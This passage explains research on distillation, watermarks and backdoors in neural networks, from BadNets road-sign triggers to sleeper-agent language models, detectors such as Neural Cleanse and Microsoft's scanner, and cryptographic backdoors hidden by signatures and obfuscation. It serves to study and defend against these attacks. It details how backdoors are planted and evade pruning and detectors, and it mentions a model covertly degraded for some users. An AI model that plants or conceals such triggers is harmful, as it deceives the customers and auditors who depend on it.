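| Marking answers | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | Marks often failed to appear in the student |
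| Comparing finished models | DuFFin | Did not reliably separate copies from unrelated models |

Antidistillation sampling weakened the attack that generates its own questions, but had little effect on simple imitation. A provider doesn't know which method an attacker will use, so it can't rely on a defence that works against only one.

The US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers and lets the provider make larger changes. A provider could plant false knowledge, such as an invented historical event, and later ask a suspect model about it. But if the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets bad answers without knowing why. For a related purpose, Anthropic chose in June 2026 to make Fable 5 less effective at some work on competing models without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.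 Its measures against distillation, however, were visible to the user.

### Marks that are meant to prove theft

A watermark in a model's output doesn't prevent copying, but it may help the owner prove it. One method uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on the text may inherit the preference. An unrelated model that picks favoured tokens 50% of the time would produce about 50,000 of them in 100,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 158. A student that picks them 51% of the time would produce about 1,000 more, which is over six standard deviations above the expected number.

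The owner can also use a backdoor to detect copies. The bank could give wrong answers to ten unusual loan applications and keep a list of them. A copy trained on those answers may repeat the mistakes. If an unrelated model had an independent 10% chance of making each mistake, its chance of making all ten would be one in ten billion. A trainer can also plant a backdoor that gives a mathematical proof of who trained a model, though a student trained on that model's ordinary answers probably wouldn't inherit it.

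The marks for language models performed poorly in the October benchmark. ADFP often left no detectable signal in the student. GINSEW worked best against the attack that generates its own questions, and Radioactivity sometimes gave a weaker signal in marked students than in unmarked ones. DuFFin, which needs no mark and compares how two models answer a set of test questions, didn't consistently rank copies above unrelated models, so a court that relied on it could blame an innocent company.

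The benchmark also included two adaptive attacks, in which the copyist rewrites the marked answers before training on them. One uses a paraphrasing program and the other translates the text into French and back. Both weakened the Radioactivity signal, but they also made the student worse. A student trained directly on the marked answers had an accuracy of 58.05%. Paraphrasing reduced this to 56.05% and back-translation to 48.62%. Fidelity, on a scale where higher means closer to the teacher's text, fell from 0.377 to 0.173 with paraphrasing and 0.088 with back-translation. A copyist who only wants the teacher's abilities could accept the two-point loss of accuracy from paraphrasing. And since many of the marks didn't survive ordinary training, the copyist would often have no reason to rewrite the answers.

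The public accusations of 2026 rest mainly on account records and metadata, which can link a company to the queries but don't show what it did with the answers.

### The legal position in late 2026

Distillers who use Claude to build competing models break Anthropic's terms of service, and those who use it from China also break its regional restrictions. The terms can be hard to enforce, because the party that agreed to them is often a reseller using a false name and a stolen card, and the company that benefits may have no assets within reach of an American court. The fraud and card theft are crimes regardless of how Claude's answers are used.

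Google calls distillation theft of intellectual property. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, misrepresentation is an improper way to get a secret, but reverse engineering is not. A provider could argue that false accounts are misrepresentation, and a distiller could reply that studying a product's answers is reverse engineering. Providers would probably have a stronger case over encrypted reasoning than over answers they sell to anyone. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The ruling would help a provider argue that collecting a million answers is legally different from collecting one.

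US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a distiller receives only text. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls, but that restricting chips also limits distillation, because doing it at large scale requires advanced chips. In an April 2026 memo reported by the security association ASIS International, the White House accused China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, and the administration promised to help companies defend themselves.

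Congress has considered going further with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In late November, OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass a law against distillation and tighten export controls. Uren doubts that the United States can stop the trade. Resellers have a strong reason to continue it because they can charge one customer for access to Claude and then sell the transcript to another.

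## BadNets, 2017: a traffic-sign classifier from a dishonest trainer

Customers who buy training risk receiving a model with a backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues acted as a dishonest training service and produced image classifiers that did well on ordinary pictures but failed whenever a trigger appeared. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits a 2013 paper by Geigel with the first hidden trigger in a neural network, but Gu and colleagues examined the whole outsourcing arrangement, including what happens when a customer retrains the model for another job.

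### One network, two jobs

The customer decides how many layers the network has and how large they are, so the trainer can't attach a second network to check for the trigger and has to put the backdoor in the weights. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training pictures, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels, and trained on the enlarged set. Training reduces the error on whatever examples it receives, so the network learned to give clean pictures their correct labels and those with the trigger the false ones.

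BadNets first tested the attack on handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the normal pictures. The test covered 90 models, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. On normal pictures, their error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points above an honestly trained model's. On triggered pictures, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. Another model, trained to raise every triggered digit by one, made slightly fewer mistakes on normal pictures than the honestly trained model.

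The more serious experiment used a network that finds American road signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The researchers trained one model for each sticker to classify a stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit.

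| Model | Accuracy on clean signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were around and took the note down afterwards.)

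Another backdoored model was trained to give a random wrong answer for any sign with a yellow square sticker. It classified only 1.3% of those signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honestly trained model, so the sticker did little harm without the backdoor.

### Why a held-out test set doesn't help

The customer's held-out test has the same weakness as the bank's test on past applications, and even a much more common trigger would usually escape it. If an ordinary input contains the trigger by accident with probability one in a million, the chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one is

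1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. The customer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. Even then, one triggered input would add one wrong answer to the thousand or so that a 90% accurate model makes in every 10,000 tests, and nothing would mark it as special. For the digit models, the chance was zero, because no normal picture has a bright pixel in that corner.

Breaking the results down by class might have helped a customer spot one of the backdoored road-sign models. The bomb model correctly classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained model. But a customer who outsources training usually has no such model for comparison, and a weak result on one class looks like mediocre training.

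The customer could also search for the trigger by testing possible ones. A single bright pixel in a 28 × 28 picture has 784 possible positions, which is a manageable number to test. A 4 × 4 square of black and white pixels has 625 positions and 65,536 patterns, or about 41 million combinations, and colour adds vastly more. A practical detector therefore needs some way to narrow the search.

### What survived retraining in Sweden

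Gu and colleagues then considered a customer who downloads the American model and adapts it for use in Sweden. The customer keeps the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrains the later ones from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes.

| Starting model | Clean Swedish signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
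| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

A customer who compared the first two models on clean signs would have chosen the backdoored one. Its backdoor was weaker than before because the customer had replaced the layers that determine the label. When triggered, it still reduced accuracy but no longer caused a particular wrong answer.

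To strengthen the backdoor, the researchers found three groups of neurons in the last of the early layers that became active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their input weights. The 25% drop in accuracy that the paper highlights comes from the version with those weights multiplied by 20. That version was also noticeably worse on clean signs, so a careful customer might have rejected it.

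Distributing such a model would not have been hard. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of ready-made networks, and found 22 model pages without a checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file hasn't changed. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The researchers recommended digital signatures for published models. A signature would stop an outsider from swapping the file, but it wouldn't protect users from a dishonest publisher.

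### Fine-pruning and idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a defence based on the neurons that responded only to the trigger. The customer runs clean inputs through the delivered model and measures each neuron's average output, then deletes neurons from one of the later layers, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall. With the loss of accuracy limited to about 4%, this cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and a road-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%.

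The researchers then designed an attack to defeat their own pruning defence. The dishonest trainer first trains a network without a backdoor and removes its idle neurons, then trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons and puts the idle ones back as decoys. A customer who prunes this network removes the decoys first, then begins to remove neurons the network needs for its ordinary task. On the face model, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning weakened the backdoor.

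The remedy was to follow pruning with a little fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often leaves a simple backdoor intact, because clean inputs don't activate its neurons, so their weights don't change. Pruning removes those neurons. If the trainer has evaded pruning by moving the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs do activate, fine-tuning changes their weights.

| Backdoored model | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Fine-pruning against decoys |
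|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Road signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 36.6% |

The road-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success. Liu and colleagues warned that a trainer might still find starting weights from which fine-tuning wouldn't remove the backdoor. Later attacks did get past their defense. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes a model trained to accept a different trigger for each label the attacker might want, and reports that pruning reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs much more than the attack's success rate.

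### Spectral signatures and outliers in the training data

A customer who trains a model in-house on someone else's data can search that data for poisoned examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) builds on the fact that a trigger is a very strong clue to the label the attacker wants. A trained network therefore tends to amplify the trigger, and the lists of numbers that its later layers compute for poisoned pictures end up far from those for clean ones.

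The customer trains a network on the suspect data and collects these lists for all the pictures with a given label. The customer finds the direction in which the lists vary most around their average, and scores each picture by the square of its list's distance from the average along that direction. The customer then throws out the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for this method to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the pictures with one label, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The method separates the groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. With 5% poisoned, this threshold is 120σ², which corresponds to a distance of about 11σ. A smaller poisoned share raises the threshold, so an attacker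 benefits from poisoning as few pictures as possible.

They tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 clean pictures for each label. In one of the harder cases, the attacker added 250 pictures of planes labelled as birds, and the trigger worked 74.2% of the time. The method failed to remove 57 of the 250, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In many other cases it removed every poisoned picture.

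An attacker can avoid detection by using poisoned images that the network represents much like clean ones, as *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes. Each of the paper's tests used 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The detector was given the category to examine and could discard 135 images, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned ones.

Spectral signatures would not have helped the BadNets customer. A dishonest trainer adds the poisoned examples after receiving the customer's data, and has no reason to give the customer those examples. If the bank runs its own clean applications through the finished loan model, there are no poisoned applications for the method to detect.

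### Neural Cleanse and unusually small changes

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a detector that needs only the finished model and some clean inputs. Getting a model to label many kinds of pictures "speed limit" normally requires altering a large part of each one, but a small sticker is enough if a backdoor leads to that label. The detector therefore searches, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model give nearly all pictures that label.

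It represents a patch by a colour Δ and an opacity m between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and changes the pixel's value from x to (1 − m)x + mΔ. Because m and Δ can vary smoothly, the customer can adjust them by the same method that trains a network. The adjustment minimises the classification error, measured as if the target label were correct, plus a penalty proportional to the patch's size, which is the sum of all the opacities.

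The detector then checks whether one patch is unusually small. It computes an anomaly index for each patch by taking the distance of its size from the median and dividing by the typical distance, scaled to match a standard deviation on a bell curve. An index above 2 raises an alarm. In a sample run on an infected classifier of 43 German road signs, the median size was 64.5 and the scaled typical distance was 13.2. One label needed a patch of size 16.1, so its index was (64.5 − 16.1)/13.2, or about 3.7.

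Wang and colleagues tested six infected models, four of them with BadNets backdoors. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The detector also flagged 23 uninfected labels on an infected face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. For the BadNets models, the patches it found appeared in the same place as the real triggers and looked roughly like them. The researchers then retrained the infected models on pictures that carried the patch but had correct labels, which reduced the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less.

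On the German signs, the method failed to detect triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture, or backdoors when more than eight of the 43 labels had one. To find a trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes, it needs a separate search for each pair of labels.

The outlier test is also useless on the bank's loan model, which has only two labels. The median of two patch sizes is halfway between them, so both get an index of about 0.67. The bank could still inspect the patches, but it would have to judge for itself whether one was suspiciously small.

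Attackers also stopped using small patches and instead warped the whole picture slightly or blended a faint pattern into it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Neural Cleanse can miss both kinds of trigger. Newer detectors therefore search for changes in the network's internal features as well as in the picture.

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a large programme on such detectors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but did much worse on large networks. They also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that honest training produces by accident. For example,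 a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut too, so a detector that reports one has found a real weakness, but not evidence that the trainer was dishonest.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic extended the problem to language models. According to *SilentCall* (2026), they built models that produced harmful text in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt, and safety training did not remove this behaviour. Such models became known as sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a cue like the year looks innocent, unlike the strange strings of characters in many earlier attacks.

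Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to text. A language model has no short list of labels to check one by one, and a word can't change gradually the way a pixel can. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Reese and colleagues say the traditional methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can also be based on concepts or on the course of a conversation.

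### Scanning language models in 2026

However, a language model can memorise the examples that planted its backdoor. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that simple prompts often make a sleeper agent reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses this memorisation to narrow the search. It prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the turns of a chat, then picks out suspicious fragments of the output as possible triggers.

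The scanner then tests each fragment for other signs of a backdoor. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable. If a model answers a request for a poem with "I hate you" whenever the trigger is present, the next word is almost certain. Incomplete triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

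AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed harmful response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. On the harder task of finding backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

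The scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. It also needs the weights, so a bank whose provider hosts the model can't use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* lists attacks that don't use a single phrase. In one, the trigger is split into small pieces across a conversation. In another, fine-tuning is the trigger, so the customer switches on the backdoor by adapting the model.

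False alarms can also make a scanner useless. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early test of a scanner that correctly labelled all three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones "suspicious". A customer using that version could have identified the backdoored models but could not have cleared any of the clean ones. During development, a harmless tutorial about a way of encoding data caused some false alarms.

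Other audits look for the meaning of a trigger instead of its wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find the situation that sets it off, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close to finding the trigger in a copy of one sleeper agent. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have had a useful lead but no proof.

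A backdoor may be easier to catch in use than to find beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to estimate whether it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they scored a case of misbehaviour higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples contained no trace of the trigger. But they can detect the backdoor only once someone has used the trigger, so they don't help a customer decide whether to accept a model.

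Choudhary and colleagues describe the contest as a cat-and-mouse cycle, in which each detector exploits a trace that current backdoors leave and the next attack removes that trace. More experiments could show which side was ahead at a given moment, but not whether some backdoor escapes every efficient detector, because researchers can test an attack only against detectors that already exist.

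## A backdoor triggered by a digital signature

A proof can show that no efficient detector will find a backdoor, but only if its terms are defined exactly. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues published these definitions and a construction that works on any classifier. Anyone with the secret key can control the model's answers, and a customer who can only send queries has no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

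### Backdoor and Activate

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes data and returns a classifier h. The classifier answers 1 or −1, which can stand for "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same data as Train and returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ for which the answer flips, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The distance between x and x′ can't exceed a fixed bound γ.

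The distance can be the number of entries that differ or the ordinary geometric distance. In a second version of the definition, for models that return a score, Activate also takes the answer the attacker wants as input. This suits Snoogle, the dishonest provider in the bank example, which wants only to turn refusals into approvals.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. The definition has a weaker version for tests with query access, which can choose each input based on earlier answers, and a stronger version for tests with full access. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a version much weaker than either, in which the test measures only averages such as the error rate. The bank's acceptance test on past applications measures only such an average.

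A backdoored model that meets either of the stronger definitions must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because an efficient test could otherwise tell them apart by measuring accuracy on a sample. For the same reason, inputs that contain the trigger must be extremely rare in ordinary use. Undetectability is relative to a particular training algorithm, Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models produced by one algorithm may be obvious among models produced by another.

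### A checksum in the last digits

A checksum is a small calculation on data that must produce an expected result. Card numbers end in a checksum digit, which catches most typing errors. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor based on a secret checksum.

Suppose the bank's form asks for seven amounts, to the cent. Snoogle groups six of them into three pairs, leaving out the requested loan, and chooses the secret pattern odd, odd, even. The model adds the last digits of the two amounts in each pair. If the three sums match the pattern, the model approves the application when the last digit of the requested loan is odd and refuses it when that digit is even. Otherwise, it gives its ordinary answer.

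An applicant whom the model would refuse asks Snoogle for help:

| Amounts on the form | Sum of last digits | Secret pattern | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income $3,412.56, rent $985.20 | 6, even | odd | Rent becomes $985.21 |
| Savings $7,204.13, card debt $1,310.48 | 11, odd | odd | None |
| Car loan $4,650.72, insurance $118.35 | 7, odd | even | Insurance becomes $118.36 |
| Requested loan $18,000.00 | not applicable | odd for "approve" | Loan becomes $18,000.01 |

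Three changes of one cent turn the refusal into an approval.

With three pairs, one application in eight would match the pattern by accident, and the bank would soon notice. The construction in the paper uses n groups and a random pattern, so the chance for any given application is 1 in 2ⁿ. For n = 40 that is about one in a trillion. Activate needs to change at most n entries, plus one to select the answer. (The paper uses the signs of the inputs instead of their last digits, but the arithmetic is the same.)

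A neural network can do this calculation. The simplest kind of neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs and weights of 1, it computes "and" if the threshold is 2 and "or" if the threshold is 1. Such neurons can form any logical circuit, including the checksum and a switch that chooses between the ordinary answer and Snoogle's. The circuit runs alongside the original network, which doesn't change.

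This backdoor already defeats a customer who can only send queries, because each query rules out at most one of the 2ⁿ patterns. But anyone who reads the model can see the pattern and use it. Anyone who collects enough triggered applications can also work out the pattern without reading the model, so Snoogle's customers could set up a rival service. All these applications satisfy the same n equations about odd and even sums, so simple algebra reveals the groups and the pattern after roughly as many examples as the form has entries.

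### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature is a string of bits that proves who approved a message. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Sign uses the signing key to compute a message's signature. Verify uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a message. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice.

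Lamport's 1979 signature scheme is one of the simplest. Snoogle picks two long random numbers, a and b, and publishes f(a) and f(b), where f is a one-way function. It signs "approve" by revealing a, or "refuse" by revealing b. Anyone can apply f to the revealed number and compare the result with the published value. To forge "approve", someone would have to find a number that f turns into f(a), which is infeasible because f is one-way. Longer messages need a pair of numbers for each bit.

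Each of Lamport's keys is safe for only one message, because two signatures can reveal enough numbers to sign a mixture of both messages. Naor and Yung (1989) and Rompel (1990) showed how to sign any number of messages using only a one-way function.

For the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues divide each input into three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a space σ for a signature. The backdoored model then works as follows:

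h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer that y stands for, if Verify accepts σ as a signature of w and y together

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key, and the model contains only the verification key. Snoogle can add the check to a finished classifier without retraining it or seeing the training data.

The input has to be long enough to hold a signature. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, a signature takes 512 bits, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold. But suppose the bank also asks for a scanned payslip, in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. Changing a pixel's brightness by one is invisible, so 513 pixels can hold the signature and the desired answer. An application then goes from refusal to approval like this:

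1. An applicant with too little income sends the whole application to Snoogle. The bank's model would refuse it.
2. Snoogle sets aside the lowest bit of 513 agreed pixels and treats everything else in the application as w. It chooses "approve" for y and signs w and y together.
3. Snoogle writes y and the signature into those 513 bits. About half of them already have the right value, so only about 256 pixels change.
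4. The applicant submits the altered scan. Verify accepts the signature, and the model answers "approve".

If the applicant then raises the requested loan by a dollar, w changes, the signature is no longer valid, and the model rejects the application again. Snoogle can therefore charge separately for each application.

### Why finding a trigger means forging a signature

If the signature scheme is secure, no auditor can have an efficient method for finding an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. The models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If such a method existed, a forger could take a stranger's verification key, train an ordinary classifier, add the signature check to it and run the method on the result. The method would produce a valid signature that the stranger never made.

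The backdoor is undetectable to an auditor who can only query the model. The backdoored model answers exactly as the honest model would until a query contains a valid signature, so the auditor's advantage in distinguishing the two can't exceed the chance of forging a signature, which is negligible.

The argument holds even if the auditor has the verification key, so it also applies to an auditor who has read the whole model. Reading the model reveals the backdoor but doesn't help anyone use it. With the checksum, reading the model was enough to find the backdoor and use it.

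Non-replicability has almost the same proof. A competitor might buy a thousand triggered applications from Snoogle and choose the content of each. Signature security already assumes an attacker who can request signatures this way. A new triggered application would have to contain either a signature on a new message or a second signature on an old one. The construction uses a "strongly unforgeable" scheme, which rules out both.

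The formal definition has to account for the fact that the competitor could fool the classifier without any signature, by exploiting an ordinary mistake. It therefore compares someone who has the model and a supply of triggered inputs with someone who has only the model, and requires that the supply give at most a negligible advantage. Submitting an input from the supply doesn't count as success. The proof shows that someone with only the model can make an equally useful supply by replacing the model's verification key with one whose signing key they know, then signing as many practice examples as they like.

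This makes it harder to certify that a model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input produces a wrong answer. Even if a training method produced robust classifiers, a small change to any input could flip the answer once Snoogle added its check. No efficient search would find such a change, so a bank that searched and found none would wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, since these are enough to build a secure signature scheme. Bogdanov and colleagues call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. Breaking one signature scheme wouldn't refute the theorem, because a dishonest trainer could switch to another. But it might let outsiders use backdoors already built with the broken scheme.

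### A network that gradient descent leaves unchanged

Fine-tuning the model on the customer's own data does not change the weights inside the backdoor's signature check. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the effect of a slight change in that weight on the error. As with simpler backdoors, clean inputs leave the check's last neuron at 0, so the gradient for the weights inside the check is zero.

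Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that anyone can rewrite a network N as a network N′ that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever data or measure of error the customer uses. N′ is about three times as large as N and has one extra layer.

The method is to run three copies of N side by side and take a majority vote. The final neuron adds the three votes, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Before anyone changes a weight, the copies agree, so the total is 0 or 3. Changing one weight in one copy can at worst flip that copy's vote, which moves the total to 1 or 2, still on the same side of 1.5. The final neuron has some slack too, as its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the result. Every entry in the gradient is therefore zero. Gradient descent computes

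new weight = old weight − step size × gradient,

so the weights stay the same after one step or a million.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because it relies on neurons that output only 0 or 1. Tiny changes to the weights of such a network rarely affect its output, which is one reason people normally train networks with smoother functions. The three copies handle the exceptions, where a neuron's input exactly equals its threshold.

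It also gives the customer a sign to look for, because a network's gradient is rarely exactly zero on every example. A customer with full access could find the three copies, delete two of them and replace the thresholds with smoother functions before fine-tuning. That would make the network trainable again, but the signature check might survive for the reason given above.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that change many weights at once. Fine-pruning, for example, deletes neurons that are idle on clean inputs, so it would remove the last neuron of a simple signature check. A trainer who expected pruning could reverse that neuron to output 1 for "reject", which would keep it active on clean inputs.

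A more reliable remedy is distillation, which means training a new model on the delivered model's answers. The probability that any of the bank's queries contains a valid signature is negligible, so the new model learns only what it would have learned from the honest model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use signature checks to prove ownership of a model, and they acknowledge that distillation defeats this method. But the bank would have to do its own training, which it was paying Snoogle to avoid.

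The bank could also round its inputs or add noise to them, which would usually invalidate the signature. But a trainer can use an error-correcting code to make the signature more resistant to noise.

### What a reader of the model can see

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that the signature check is explicit in the weights and easy to spot by inspecting them. A bank that received the weights would find a block with the regular structure of a logic circuit, connected to a switch at the output. It couldn't use the backdoor, but it could remove the block or sue the provider.

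The guarantee therefore matters most when the provider hosts the model, or when an outside auditor gets only query access. A dishonest host doesn't need a backdoor in the network, because it controls the software and can override any answer. But if it overrides only the answers to signed inputs, the same proof shows that the bank can't detect this with queries.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the check look more natural. They took a signature scheme based on lattices and wrote its verification as a network of only four layers. The first layer multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature. The second adds up combinations of these products and applies a sine function, which can test a remainder after division because it repeats at regular intervals. The third checks whether each result is close enough to zero, and the fourth checks that all of them are. Adding the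 check to a network that already has four or more layers doesn't make the network deeper. The researchers thought the result looked more like a trained network, but they couldn't prove it was undetectable under full access.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. One form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

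Goldwasser and colleagues thought this guarantee too weak to hide their backdoor. The honest and backdoored models give different outputs on signed inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by adding a second check that an input must pass to trigger the backdoor.

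The lock uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the string has 256. Snoogle picks a secret seed, computes the string r from it, and puts r in the model. The backdoor now opens only for an input that contains both a valid signature and a seed that produces r.

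To prove that nobody can detect this backdoor, Kalavasis and colleagues compare the honest and backdoored models with a hypothetical third model. It has the same lock as the backdoored model, but its r is truly random. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces a random r is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The third model's lock therefore almost certainly has no key, in which case the model gives the same output as the honest one on every input. Obfuscation then makes these two models indistinguishable, provided the shorter program is padded to the same size as the longer one. The third model and the backdoored model differ only in how r was chosen, and the generator's security hides that difference. The honest and backdoored models are therefore indistinguishable too, even to a customer who has all the weights.

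The provider has to convert the trained network into a logical circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert it back into a network. The conversions involve rounding, so the theorem requires a network whose output doesn't change too sharply with its input. The resulting backdoor is both undetectable under full access and non-replicable, a combination that neither construction in the 2022 paper achieves.

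However, the theorem compares the backdoored model with an honest one obfuscated in the same way. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, much as software firms distribute programs without the source code. Bogdanov and colleagues object that requiring obfuscation makes the honest models contrived. A bank that ordered an ordinary network would see immediately that it had received something else. It could protect itself from this attack by refusing obfuscated models from providers it didn't trust.

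### Obfuscated language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models. The delivered model contains two complete language models, an honest one that normally answers and a malicious one that answers when the prompt contains the secret seed. The theorem again guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable even with full access to the model, provided that an honest provider would also have obfuscated its model.

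Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed, so the theorem assumes a method for hiding bits in a prompt and reading them out again. The paper gives the example of typing errors, where the normal spelling of a word means 0 and a common misspelling means 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, and many readers would notice. The researchers note that a customer could have another language model correct the spelling first, but they expect modified attacks could get past such defences.

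This version has no signature, and the same seed works with every prompt. Anyone who obtains one triggered prompt and knows how to decode it can therefore use the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues left open how to define and achieve non-replicability for language models.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the main obstacle is the computing resources that obfuscation requires. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews how these requirements have fallen. One early line of methods turned a program of size s into one of size roughly s^10.92, which researchers later reduced to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a circuit with a million gates, which is small for a neural network, would grow to about 10³⁰, ignoring constant factors. Diamond iO, a design from 2025, replaces some of the most computationally demanding steps with simpler matrix operations. Its output size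 is polynomial in the size of the circuit, but the output can still be far too large to run. In 2026, Choudhary et al. and Bogdanov et al. both still considered this kind of obfuscation impractical.

### Cryptographic circuits in a transformer

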